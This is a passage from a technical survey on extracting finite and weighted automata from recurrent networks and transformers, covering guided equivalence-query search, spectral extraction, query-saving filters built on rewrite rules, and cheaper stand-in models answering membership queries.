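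A single region can also make the search stop much too early. In the earlier example, where the number of b's must leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. The search checks the empty string, a and b, and the network rejects all three. With only one region and one state, no conflict can arise, so the search returns "equivalent" without trying bbb.

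Weiss and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They supply one accepted and one rejected string, which the search checks at every query. They also make the first split along the ten numbers in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which can create up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds only one region, using a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the points on either side.

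Every counterexample is genuine, as with random testing, but an answer of "equivalent" may be wrong. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the hypothesis and the abstraction does not prove that either one matches the network.

### Networks that passed their tests without learning the language

The method is fast on small languages. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages with automata of at most five states, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. For 36 networks, the search ended with an automaton for exactly the language used in training. For one, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. On comparable networks, Omlin and Giles's grid method did not produce a complete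 automaton in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

Balanced brackets are a harder test, because random strings rarely contain them. Weiss and colleagues trained two RNNs on strings of letters and brackets and gave each search method 400 seconds. For one of the networks, random testing found the counterexample "))" after 0.4 seconds and "(()i)ma" after another 32.6 seconds, then nothing more. The guided search found ten counterexamples, taking at most 11 seconds for each. Most consisted only of nested brackets, each nested more deeply than the last.

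The automata from the guided search handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Those from random testing handled two or three levels and agreed on 87% and 94%. Measuring agreement on the training strings favours the guided search, because those strings were built to contain deep nests. A random tester that built its strings in the same way would have produced nested brackets much more often. But setting up such a tester requires knowing beforehand that brackets matter, whereas the guided search gets this information from the network.

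The ninth of the ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found within seconds that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random testing found no such error in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues report that many networks with perfect scores on large test sets made similarly simple mistakes.

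For the email network, the search was better at finding errors than at describing the network. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton with close to chance accuracy on the training strings. L* did not finish the next revision within the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### Weighted automata

Networks that output a number, such as a probability or the strength of a sentiment, call for a weighted finite automaton (WFA) instead of a DFA. A WFA with n states has a row α of n starting weights, a column β of n final weights, and an n × n matrix A_σ for each letter σ. The value of a string σ₁σ₂…σₘ is the product

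f(σ₁σ₂…σₘ) = α · A_σ₁ · A_σ₂ · … · A_σₘ · β.

For example, a two-state WFA can count the a's in a string. It starts with the weights (1, 0). The matrix for a adds the first weight to the second, and the matrix for b changes nothing. Reading aba gives (1, 1), then (1, 1) again, then (1, 2). The final weights are 0 and 1, so the output is the second weight, 2.

A WFA's configuration is its row of weights at a given point. A DFA is always in exactly one state, whereas a WFA spreads weight over all its states and can have infinitely many configurations. A method that assigns each hidden state of a network to a single automaton state therefore does not work for WFAs.

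*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach of Weiss and colleagues to weighted finite automata. The learner is Balle and Mohri's version of L*, whose observation table contains numbers. The table is closed when extending any access word by one letter gives a row that is a weighted sum of the access words' rows. An RNN's outputs are too noisy for this to hold exactly, so the learner breaks the table into components of decreasing size and ignores those below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the learner also ignores the latest counterexample, and the search returns it again. The learner then lowers the threshold.

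### Searching with regression

Okudono and colleagues replace the regions with a function p that predicts the WFA's configuration from the RNN's hidden state. They fit p with Gaussian process regression, which draws a smooth function through known points. Each point pairs the hidden state and the configuration that the program computes for a string tested so far.

The search keeps a queue of candidate strings, which at first contains only the empty string, and repeats these steps:

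1. Take the string with the highest priority. If it is longer than a limit L, answer "equivalent" and stop.
2. Run the RNN and the WFA on the string. If their outputs differ by at least 0.05, return it as a counterexample.
3. Check p for consistency. If p places an earlier string near the new one, but the earlier string's true configuration is not near its predicted one, fit p again using all the strings tested so far.
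4. Count the tested strings that p places in the new string's neighbourhood. If there are more than M, do not extend the string. Otherwise, add each of its one-letter extensions to the queue, with a priority equal to the distance between the new string and the nearest other tested string.
5. If the queue is empty, answer "equivalent" and stop.

The priorities direct the search towards unexplored parts of the space. The threshold M determines how thoroughly the search covers each neighbourhood before moving on, so a larger M means a longer search.

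Two configurations x and y are neighbours if the sum of βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all n states is less than 0.05²/n, where βᵢ is the final weight of state i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their current outputs then differ by less than 0.05, but their outputs may diverge after further letters. A state with a final weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, even if its values in x and y determine later outputs.

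### How it compares with trying strings in order

Okudono and colleagues tested the method on RNNs trained to imitate randomly generated WFAs, which had 10 to 20 states, alphabets of 4 to 15 letters, and outputs between 0 and 1. The RNNs were two-layer LSTMs, each trained on 9,000 strings of up to 20 letters. The length limit L was also 20.

The alternative was breadth-first search, which tries strings in order of length without using hidden states. It stops if it gets n strings past the previous counterexample without finding another. The table gives averages for RNNs trained on strings drawn from a uniform distribution.

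| Search method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| Breadth-first, n = 500 | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| Breadth-first, n = 1,000 | 8.92 | 3,107 |
| Breadth-first, n = 2,000 | 6.04 | 4,110 |
| Breadth-first, n = 3,000 | 5.25 | 5,078 |
| Breadth-first, n = 5,000 | 4.21 | 6,549 |

On uniform data, breadth-first search with n = 5,000 was slightly more accurate than the best regression search and took about the same time, so reading the hidden states brought no benefit. Both methods were accurate, with a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Okudono and colleagues suggest that when the training data cover all strings evenly, every string is informative, so the number of counterexamples matters more than their quality.

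A second experiment used only training strings in which no letter returned after another had replaced it, so aabccc was allowed but aaba was not. Regression with M = 2 had the lowest average error overall. With 15 letters and 15 states, its error was 5.78 × 10⁻⁴, against 6.40 × 10⁻⁴ for breadth-first search with n = 5,000. With 10 letters and 15 states, however, breadth-first search had the lower error, 5.08 × 10⁻⁴ against 7.15 × 10⁻⁴. Each of these figures is an average over only five WFAs.

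### Counterexamples from inputs the network never saw

The restriction rules out almost all long strings. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion strings of 20 letters over a four-letter alphabet, only 27,592 satisfy it. Training gives no reason to expect sensible output from the network on the rest, and a counterexample from among these makes the learner fit arbitrary behaviour. Okudono and colleagues think M = 2 did well because a small threshold keeps the search away from many such strings. They had no method for choosing M in advance, and they proposed restricting the search to a specified set of strings as future work.

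Weiss and colleagues regarded the same kind of counterexample as a success, because it showed that the email network accepted strings that were not email addresses. Which view is right depends on the purpose of the extraction, as does the choice of a test distribution. Someone who wants a compact account of the network's normal behaviour can filter counterexamples before they reach the learner, but the resulting automaton will describe the network only on the permitted strings.

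### When the search stops too early

Okudono and colleagues also trained an RNN on a function that no WFA can compute exactly. Its inputs are strings of digits and brackets. The output is 0 if the brackets do not balance and 1 − (1/2)ᴺ if they balance with N levels of nesting, so one level gives 1/2 and two levels give 3/4. The extracted WFA had three states and recognised one level of nesting with M = 5, and had six states and recognised two levels with M = 15.

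A WFA cannot track unlimited nesting, so some limit on the depth is unavoidable. But a limit of one level reflects a failure of the search. The three-state WFA assigns 0 to "(())", whose correct value is 3/4, and a program could find this counterexample by checking all 22,621 strings of four or fewer characters over this alphabet.

The definition of a neighbourhood may explain the failure. In the three-state WFA, the second state has a final weight of zero. After "(", that state has a weight of about 1/2 and the others have none. After ")", which no continuation can balance, all three states have practically no weight. The formula puts these two configurations at a distance of practically zero, although adding ")" gives a value of about 1/2 for the first string and 0 for the second. A search that treats them as neighbours can abandon promising strings because it has already seen enough strings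 that cannot be balanced.

The search can also fail to stop if the tested strings remain scattered, because no neighbourhood fills up and the queue keeps growing. The limit L ends the search when the most promising candidate is longer than any string in the training data, on the assumption that shorter candidates are unlikely to be counterexamples either. This heuristic saves time, but it does not bound how often the WFA is wrong.

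A random test of the kind Angluin proposed does provide such a bound, and a learner can use both methods. It can run the guided search first and, if that finds no counterexample, use a random test of the appropriate size to decide whether to accept the hypothesis. The PAC guarantee then still holds.

The extracted WFAs ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. An RNN took about 30 milliseconds per evaluation on a GPU, while a WFA took 0.023 milliseconds on a CPU. A WFA could therefore replace the network where it is accurate enough.

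### Extraction without equivalence queries

*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) avoids the equivalence problem by asking no equivalence queries. It extracts a WFA from a model's outputs alone, arranging them in a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for each prefix u, a column for each suffix v, and the model's output on uv in each cell. A function has an exact WFA only if its full, infinite Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the rank equals the smallest possible number of states. For the function that counts a's, each entry is the number of a's in u plus the number in v. This matrix has rank 2, which matches the two-state WFA above.

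Ayache and colleagues generate random strings, take prefixes and suffixes from them, and query the model to fill in a finite part of the matrix. For each letter σ, they also fill in a table of the model's outputs on uσv, where u is a prefix and v is a suffix. This method, called spectral extraction, then uses a singular value decomposition to reduce the main table to a chosen rank r, and matrix formulas to turn the result into a WFA with r states. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and four letters, the tables have 3.2 million entries in total, although many entries refer to the same string.

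On 48 synthetic problems from an earlier competition, the WFAs assigned probabilities close to those of the RNNs in all but two cases. Ayache and colleagues also used two real data sets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of fuel-consumption readings from trucks. On the truck data, large WFAs gave negative values to more than 40% of the evaluation strings, although a probability cannot be negative. This hardly changed the accuracy score, because the score weights each string by the probability the RNN assigns it, and these strings were very unlikely.

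Spectral extraction needs no access to hidden states and always finishes. But the user has to choose the rank and the number of strings beforehand, and the procedure doesn't search for strings on which the result is wrong. L* with a guided search can correct its hypothesis as it runs.

When a model's hidden states are inaccessible, another approach is to compare the hypothesis with a second automaton learned from labelled data. *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning* does this for a classifier of handwritten digits.

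### Exact answers from logical solvers

Some small networks can be checked exactly against the hypothesis. In a binarized network, weights and activations can take only two values. If the inputs are also a fixed number of yes/no values, the network is equivalent to a finite logical formula, and so is the hypothesis. A logical solver can then search for an input on which the two formulas differ. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network and the hypothesis are equivalent. Shih and colleagues used solvers this way in 2019.

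Unlike the other methods in this section, the solver can prove equivalence, so its answer "equivalent" is as reliable as a counterexample. However, it needs the network's weights, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The method also requires inputs of fixed length, so a proof for strings of 20 symbols does not cover strings of 21.

### Transformers

At each position, a transformer uses all the earlier symbols directly instead of carrying a hidden state from one symbol to the next. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that it must still represent something like a state if it recognises a regular language. They apply the search of Weiss and colleagues to the activations just before the output layer. They extract Moore machines, which are like DFAs except that each state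 can have any label instead of just "accept" or "reject".

Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on seven regular languages, three times each, using strings of 32 symbols. In 19 of the 21 cases, the search recovered exactly the machine that had produced the training labels. They conclude that the method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language.

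The results for parity show that the search can miss a network's errors on long strings. Parity is the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones. On average, the transformers made no mistakes for the first 17 symbols or so, but near the end of 100-symbol strings they were right only 46% of the time. The search still returned the correct parity machine in two of the three runs, each in less than a quarter of a second. Near the end of the long strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time. The search goes through short strings first, and the transformers behaved like the parity machine on those, so it stopped before reaching the lengths at which they failed.

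In another experiment, the extraction did reveal what the transformers had learned. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers using only strings that belonged to the language. For the language of strings containing only ones, the transformers scored 0% near the end of the test strings, and the extracted machines agreed completely with the transformers. The machines lacked the state that a correct machine enters at the first zero and never leaves. No training string had reached that state, so the transformers had not learned it.

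Adriaensen and Maene contrast their method with that of Zhang and colleagues, who trained an RNN to imitate the transformer and then extracted a DFA from the RNN. The regions in Zhang and colleagues' method divide the RNN's hidden states, so they may not correspond to anything in the transformer.

More recently, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* set out a way to turn a one-layer transformer of the kind used in language models into a WFA. It begins by rewriting the attention mechanism as an RNN. At the last position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors vᵢ, one for each symbol so far:

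(Σ vᵢ e^(q·kᵢ)) / (Σ e^(q·kᵢ)).

The vectors vᵢ and kᵢ depend on the i-th symbol, and the query vector q depends on the last one. Both sums grow by one term per symbol, so an RNN can compute the average by updating its state as it reads. The paper's update rule already stores the average, so the further division in its output formula is a mistake, and removing it corrects the result.

The query vector q poses a more serious difficulty, because the RNN needs q from the start but q depends on a symbol the RNN has not yet read. The construction therefore gives a different RNN for each possible q. In the paper's one-layer model, q depends only on the last symbol, so a single RNN could keep a separate average for every symbol in the vocabulary, but its state would be very large if the vocabulary were large.

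The second step applies spectral extraction to the RNN, using every string of up to θ symbols as both a prefix and a suffix. If the resulting matrix has rank r, a WFA with r states reproduces the RNN exactly on strings of up to θ symbols. Otherwise, the error depends on how well a rank-r matrix approximates the full one.

The number of strings grows exponentially with θ. For a two-letter alphabet and θ = 10, there are 2,047 strings, and the matrix has about 4.2 million entries. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, θ = 2 gives 2.5 billion strings and more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The paper suggests sampling the matrix or using regularities in attention to reduce the computation, but it reports no experiments on real transformers, citing these computational difficulties.

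## Deducing answers from earlier answers and known properties

Random testing and guided search answer equivalence queries, but the target model must still answer the membership queries, sometimes millions of them. Many of these queries are unnecessary because their answers follow from earlier answers and known properties of the target. Filters between the learner and the target deduce these answers and forward only the remaining queries.

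### Caching and prefix closure

The simplest filter is a cache, which stores every answer in case the learner queries the same string again. L* often repeats queries because different entries in its table can stand for the same string. For example, the row a with the test word b and the row ab with the empty test word both stand for ab. A cache makes no errors as long as the target always classifies the same string the same way.

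Other filters rely on a property of the target. Hungar, Niese and Steffen (2003), in *Domain-Specific Optimization in Automata Learning*, used several of them to learn how a telephone switch behaves with up to three phones attached. Each membership query tested whether a given sequence of inputs and outputs could occur. Answering one took about a minute and a half because it required operating the real switch and waiting for its timeouts.

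If a sequence can occur, so can all its prefixes. The filter can therefore accept every prefix of an accepted string and reject every extension of a rejected one. These two rules alone reduced the number of membership queries by a factor of 3.6 to 4.5.

Hungar and colleagues then added filters for two more properties. The switch always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so once one response has been recorded, the filter can reject any sequence with a different response in that place. Unconnected phones don't affect each other. If phone A calls phone B and then phone C's receiver goes up, C's receiver could equally have gone up earlier, and any of the three phones could have taken C's role. The table shows the effect on one of the largest cases, an automaton with 80 states.

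| Filters in use | Membership queries | Time at 1.5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132,340 | 138 days |
| Prefix closure | 36,374 | 38 days |
| Prefix closure and determinism | 2,007 | 50 hours |
| All of these, plus independence and symmetry | 288 | 7 hours |

Researchers still use prefix closure in this way, for example in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025). Similarly, in many machines and network protocols, every output after the first error is also an error. The learner in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) therefore stops each query at the first error.

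They also gave the learner a specification of exactly which input sequences lead to errors. With it, the learner needed 8,368 symbols of input on average to learn a 115-state component of a lithography machine. Without the specification, it found only 73 states within the limit of a million symbols, and a standard algorithm found 27.

### Rewrite rules as advice

Fica and Otop let the user describe many such properties as rewrite rules. A rule l → r means that replacing l with r anywhere in a string never changes whether the target accepts it. For example, the rule aa → a means doing a twice in a row has the same effect as doing it once, as when a closes a connection. The rule ba → ab means the order of neighbouring a's and b's does not matter.

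When a membership query arrives, the filter applies the rules to the string until none of them fits. It then looks up the result, called the string's normal form, in the cache instead of the original string. This works only if the rewriting always ends and the result does not depend on the order in which the filter applies the rules. The rule aa → a meets both conditions, since each step shortens the string and every run of a's ends up as a single a.

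Suppose the target accepts strings that contain a's or b's but not both. Repeating an a makes no difference to this target, so the rule aa → a holds. Some of the learner's queries then look like this:

| String | Normal form | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | Call to the target |
| aa | a | Cached answer for a |
| aaa | a | Cached answer for a |
| ba | ba | Call to the target |
| baa | ba | Cached answer for ba |
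| abba | abba | Call to the target |

The rules also help with equivalence queries, because a correct hypothesis has to obey them. For each rule l → r and each state of the hypothesis, the filter follows l and r from that state and checks that they reach the same state. If they don't, there is some suffix v that the hypothesis accepts from one of the two states reached and rejects from the other. Let u be the access word of the state where both paths began. The hypothesis accepts one of ulv and urv and rejects the other, while the target accepts both or rejects both, so exactly one of them is a counterexample, and a single membership query shows which. The learner already has suitable words u and v in its table.

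In the example, suppose the learner tries b before a. The target rejects the empty string ε and accepts b, so b becomes an access word. The target also accepts a, so the learner treats a as leading to the same state as b. The target then accepts bb and rejects ba. In the resulting two-state hypothesis, a leads from ε to b, and a second a leads back to ε. The hypothesis therefore accepts a and rejects aa, which breaks the rule. The cache already contains the target's answer for a, so the filter can return aa as a counterexample without calling the target.

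This counterexample shows the learner that a and b lead to different states, since the target accepts aa but rejects ba. The learner adds a as an access word and as a test word, then adds ab to close the table, which gives the correct four-state automaton. The finished table has 18 entries but only 14 different strings, so ordinary caching saves four calls. Those 14 strings have only 10 normal forms, so the rule saves another four.

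### How much the rules save

Fica and Otop measured the reduction in queries on artificial automata. In one set of experiments, the target combined two automata that read separate alphabets, so the relative order of letters from different alphabets did not matter. The components were either automata that search for fixed patterns or random automata. In another set, the targets were random automata with one repeatable letter (aa → a). The table gives the average reduction, with the range in brackets.

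| Targets | Membership queries | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent pattern automata | 61% (47% to 83%) | 94% (91% to 98%) |
| Two independent random automata | 64% (45% to 82%) | 98% (96% to 99%) |
| One repeatable letter | 5% (−9% to 20%) | 15% (0% to 29%) |

For the 952-state target mentioned earlier, which combines automata of 28 and 34 states, the rules cut membership queries to 1,162,988, about a quarter of the original number, and equivalence queries to four. At a tenth of a second per membership query, the run would take 32 hours instead of five days.

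Independence saves so many calls because many strings share a normal form. Five letters for one automaton and five for the other can be interleaved in 252 ways, and one call gives the answer for all of them. By contrast, the rule aa → a merges only strings that contain consecutive a's.

With a repeatable letter, the number of membership queries rose in 16 of the 100 targets, by 4.5% on average. Fica and Otop attribute this to some counterexamples being more informative than others. When a hypothesis breaks a rule, the learner gets the filter's counterexample instead of the one the oracle would have given, and may add a different test word. Each new test word adds a column to the table, and the learner must fill in an entry for every row. If the test word separates only a few states, the learner may need more columns to find the rest. Filling them can take more queries than the rule saves.

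*Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (Kopystiański and Otop, 2026) explains why the rule aa → a has so little effect on equivalence queries. L* mostly learns the property through membership queries. If an access word ends in a, adding another a gives a string with the same answers, so the hypothesis already stays in the same state. The rule helps only where the learner has mistaken two states for one, as it did with a and b in the example.

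Partial knowledge of the automaton can be more useful. In another experiment, Fica and Otop gave the filter 10 to 20 transitions from each of 100 random automata with 500 to 1,000 states. They wrote these transitions as rules that apply only at the start of a string. The filter reduced membership queries by 26% and equivalence queries only slightly.

### Rules for trees

Kopystiański and Otop extended the method to tree automata, which classify trees (such as web pages or mathematical expressions) instead of strings. A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves and assigns a state to each subtree. The rules can now contain variables that stand for subtrees. For example, f(X, f(Y, Z)) → f(f(X, Y), Z) is the associative law, meaning that the grouping of the parts does not matter.

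Checking a hypothesis against such a rule takes more computation than for strings, because the filter may have to try every combination of states for the variables. Three variables and 200 states give eight million combinations. But the check runs on the hypothesis, so it needs no calls to the target.

The experiments covered associativity and a form of distributivity, g(f(X, Y)) → f(g(X), g(Y)). Under this distributivity rule, applying g to a combination gives the same result as applying it to each part and then combining them. For example, making a whole paragraph bold has the same effect as making each half bold. In the experiments with exact equivalence queries, the associativity rule reduced the number of these queries by 78.5% on average and the distributivity rule by 64%.

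Kopystiański and Otop then replaced the exact oracle with tests on random trees, as would be necessary for a neural network. In the next table, accuracy is the share of runs that ended with the correct automaton.

| | Associativity | Distributivity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the rule | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy with the rule | 96.7% | 91.2% |
| Average time without the rule | 6.22 seconds | 6.65 seconds |
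| Average time with the rule | 8.18 seconds | 7.94 seconds |

The improvement in accuracy makes sense because a hypothesis must now satisfy the associativity rule as well as pass the random test, and the rule excludes many wrong hypotheses that the test might miss.

With associativity, the learner asked fewer equivalence queries, but the trees used to answer them contained more nodes in total. Kopystiański and Otop found this surprising and have not explained it. If a test stops at the first disagreement, the rule may mainly have avoided short tests of poor early hypotheses, which would explain a small saving but not an increase. For distributivity, they estimate that the rule saves time overall if a membership query takes at least 0.534 milliseconds per node.

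A third rule, f(X, Y) → f(Y, X), saved no equivalence queries. It allows two neighbouring subtrees to be swapped, and the learner's table already shows that they can be for every pair of states.

### When the oracle cannot answer

In the methods so far, the target can answer any query that the filter cannot. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) deals with an oracle that sometimes replies "don't know". The oracle may also supply facts of the form "if the first string is accepted, so is the second".

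The application is checking that a system never reaches a forbidden configuration. The learner looks for a set of configurations that includes every starting configuration and no forbidden one, and that the system can never leave. Many sets may meet these conditions, so for some configurations there is no single correct answer to whether they belong in the set. But if the system can move from one configuration to another, any suitable set that contains the first must also contain the second.

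The learner leaves the unknown entries in its table blank and uses a logical solver to fill them in so that the table gives an automaton and agrees with all the known facts. In one example, two tokens move along a track in opposite directions, with t standing for a position with a token and e for an empty one. The oracle accepts tt, a starting configuration, and rejects tet, because the tokens are about to collide.

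Suppose the learner first tries a single state, so all rows of the table must be identical. The row for t has "yes" under the ending t and "no" under the ending et. The row for e must then have "yes" under t, which would mean that the string et is accepted, but the row for ε must have "no" under et, which would mean that the same string is rejected. The solver finds that no way of filling the blanks works and identifies the rows responsible, and the learner adds e and t as possible new states.

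Stan and colleagues tested the method on 28 models, and it solved 23 of them. A learner that treated every "don't know" as "no" solved 17, and one that treated it as "yes" solved 18. The new method did not always need fewer queries. On the 13 models that every version solved, it averaged 203 membership queries, compared with 591 for the "no" learner and 146 for the "yes" learner.

The method would need some care in extraction, where there is only one target. If a language model's reply is neither a clear yes nor a clear no, a learner could leave that entry blank. But unless the value the solver fills in follows from a known fact, it is a guess about the model, chosen to make the table consistent. Such a guess does no harm in verification, because any set that passes the final check is a valid solution.

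### When the assumed property is false

A deduced answer is certain to be correct only if the target has the assumed property. Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the target. In their experiments and those on tree automata, every target satisfied the rules, but a trained network may satisfy a rule on most strings and break it on others.

A false property can also make the learner add states that the target does not have. Suppose the target accepts strings with an even number of a's, but the filter wrongly assumes prefix closure. The target rejects a, so the filter rejects aa without querying the target, which accepts it. The learner's first hypothesis accepts only strings without a's.

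Suppose a random test now uses baa, for which the filter has no answer. The target accepts it, so baa is a genuine counterexample. To find the mistake, the learner removes the b and queries aa, and the filter again returns no. The learner then treats b and ε as leading to different states and adds a state, although they lead to the same state in the target.

Kruger and colleagues measured how often wrong assumptions lead to a wrong result. They used 18 models of programs that implement TLS, a protocol for secure internet connections, and gave the learner specifications of varying quality. One version of the learner used the specification only to choose its queries. Another assumed that every sequence the specification forbids leads to an error. A third also assumed that every sequence the specification allows is free of errors. The table shows the share of runs that produced a wrong automaton.

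| Specification | Only guides queries | Forbidden sequences assumed to be errors | Allowed sequences also assumed error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Written by hand, correct but incomplete | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Exact, then altered in four transitions | 0% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Learned from 10,000 random sequences | 0% | 87.1% | 95.1% |

The handwritten specification contained no false prohibitions, but the third learner failed every time because it treated the specification as complete. Using a specification only as a guide was always safe, since every answer still came from the target, but it usually saved little on these models.

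The same problem arose with VPL*, which treated every badly formed bracket string as rejected by da Silva and Yovine's transformer and so left out many that the transformer accepted. Similarly, a filter based on the rule that every email address contains an @ sign would have hidden that the network studied by Weiss and colleagues accepted "25.net". In both cases the filter removes the behaviour that an analyst would most want to see. Unlike random noise, these errors all follow the assumed rule, and repeating a query does not remove them.

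### Testing a property before using it

The remedy is to test the property on the target before extraction begins. For a rewrite rule, one can generate pairs of strings that the rule treats as equivalent, query the target on both strings in each pair, and count how often the answers differ. The earlier calculation for random tests also applies, so 300 random pairs are enough to detect a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

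The pairs should resemble the strings the learner will ask about, including long ones. A rule that holds at length 10 may fail at length 100, as Adriaensen and Maene's parity transformers showed.

Comparing each string with its normal form is better than testing single rewriting steps, because small errors can add up. Turning bbbbbaaaaa into aaaaabbbbb with the rule ba → ab takes 25 steps. If each step changed the target's answer 1% of the time, the answers for the first and last strings could differ up to 25% of the time. A rule that passes these tests may still fail on rare strings, which is one reason to check some deduced answers with real calls during extraction.

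If the tests reveal violations, one can still use the rule to look for counterexamples. Fica and Otop note that advice can serve equivalence queries alone, leaving every membership query to the target. When a hypothesis breaks a rule on a pair of strings, the filter would then call the target on both instead of inferring the second answer from the first. If the hypothesis is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the target also breaks the rule there, and the filter can report the pair to the analyst.

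## Letting a cheaper model answer in place of the target

A filter can deduce an answer only if earlier answers and known properties of the target determine it. A stand-in, which is a cheaper model that reads the same inputs as the target, can answer every membership query even when nobody knows any useful properties of the target, but any of its answers may be wrong.

### The two-stage procedure

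The procedure spends a limited number of calls on the target and then lets the learner query the stand-in as often as it needs to:

1. Run the target on a set of inputs and record its answers.
2. Use most of these labelled inputs to train a stand-in or to choose one from existing models. Use the rest to measure how often it agrees with the target.
3. Run the learner, with the stand-in answering its membership queries.
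4. When the learner proposes a hypothesis, test it on new inputs labelled by the target.
5. If the target and the hypothesis disagree on an input, run the stand-in on it too. If the stand-in agrees with the target, give the learner the input as a counterexample. If the stand-in agrees with the hypothesis, add the input to the labelled set, retrain or replace the stand-in, and fill in the learner's table again.

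The last step is needed because L* processes a counterexample by searching for the point where the answer flips. If the stand-in makes the same mistake as the hypothesis, the answers at both ends of this search match, so there may be no flip to find.

One of several possible stand-ins is a student, a small model trained to reproduce the target's answers. Researchers call this training knowledge distillation and the target the teacher. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines distillation as choosing, from a class of models, the one whose outputs have the smallest total difference from the target's on the labelled inputs. The survey treats this as an attack because it lets outsiders copy a proprietary model through its public interface.

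An existing smaller model can stand in for the target without any training. Calls to the target are then needed only to check whether the two models agree closely enough. Suitable candidates are easy to find. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. But models with similar benchmark scores can still give different answers. Two models that each get 75% of the questions right will disagree on half of them if they never miss the same question.

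An automaton extracted earlier can also stand in for the target, and it may be very fast, as Okudono and colleagues' weighted automata were. Running L* on a DFA only returns the smallest equivalent DFA, so a DFA stand-in is mainly useful for extracting another kind of description, such as rules. The automaton's negative answers must also be based on evidence. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small state machines from logs of language-model agents, using only positive examples. These machines are useful for predicting an agent's next step, but the agent might still produce a sequence that is missing from the logs.

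### When a stand-in saves money

Suppose the learner needs N answers, and the procedure makes n real calls in total, including those that test hypotheses. Let c_t be the cost of one call to the target and c_s the cost of one call to the stand-in. Direct extraction costs N·c_t, while extraction with a stand-in costs n·c_t + N·c_s. The stand-in therefore saves money when

n < N(1 − c_s/c_t).

If the stand-in answers N = 200,000 queries at c_s = $0.0001 each, and the method makes n = 10,000 real calls to the target at c_t = $0.01 each, the total cost is $20 + $100 = $120. Sending every query to the target would cost $2,000. At these prices, the method saves money as long as it makes fewer than 198,000 real calls. Training a student adds a fixed cost, which would have to reach $1,880 to cancel the saving.

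Real calls make up $100 of the $120 bill, so even a free stand-in would save only $20. Testing hypotheses can use up many of these calls. With Angluin's sample sizes for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ten equivalence queries need up to about 6,800 real calls, which leaves about 3,200 for training and choosing the stand-in.

The condition does not account for the stand-in's accuracy. If the stand-in disagrees with the target on 1% of the learner's queries, 2,000 of the 200,000 answers are wrong. Buying more labelled inputs does not always make the stand-in more accurate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports experiments in which some student language models matched their teachers less closely after training on more of the teachers' responses.

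### Explaining large language models through smaller ones

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough test of existing models as stand-ins, but for feature attributions rather than rules or automata. Feature attributions score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. The paper used two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which remove random parts of the input, record the model's answers to the altered versions, and fit a simple local model to those answers. The local model's weights are the scores. Kernel SHAP weights the altered inputs so that the scores approximate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory.

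Each explanation took 1,000 altered inputs, so explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o, the most expensive model in the study, would take 50,000 calls and cost more than $100. Liu and colleagues instead computed the explanations on cheaper models and applied them to the expensive one. They used 12 language models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of 2,210 sentences, answer 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions, and give short answers to 200 factual questions.

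A stand-in must first pass a screening test for the whole task. Liu and colleagues measure the fidelity of an explanation by how often its local model predicts the target's answers to altered inputs. For a sample of inputs on which the two language models give the same answer, they compute

d = (fidelity of the stand-in's explanation) − 0.9 × (fidelity of the target's own explanation).

After each new input, they calculate a 99% confidence interval for the average of d. The stand-in passes if the whole interval is above zero. It fails if the whole interval is below zero, or if the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs.

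Checking the interval after every input makes a false pass more likely than the 99% level suggests, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. In practice, however, an average of 98.9% of the stand-ins that passed were suitable, and those that passed wrongly still reached over 89% of the target's fidelity. With LIME, the test also rejected about a fifth to a quarter of the suitable stand-ins.

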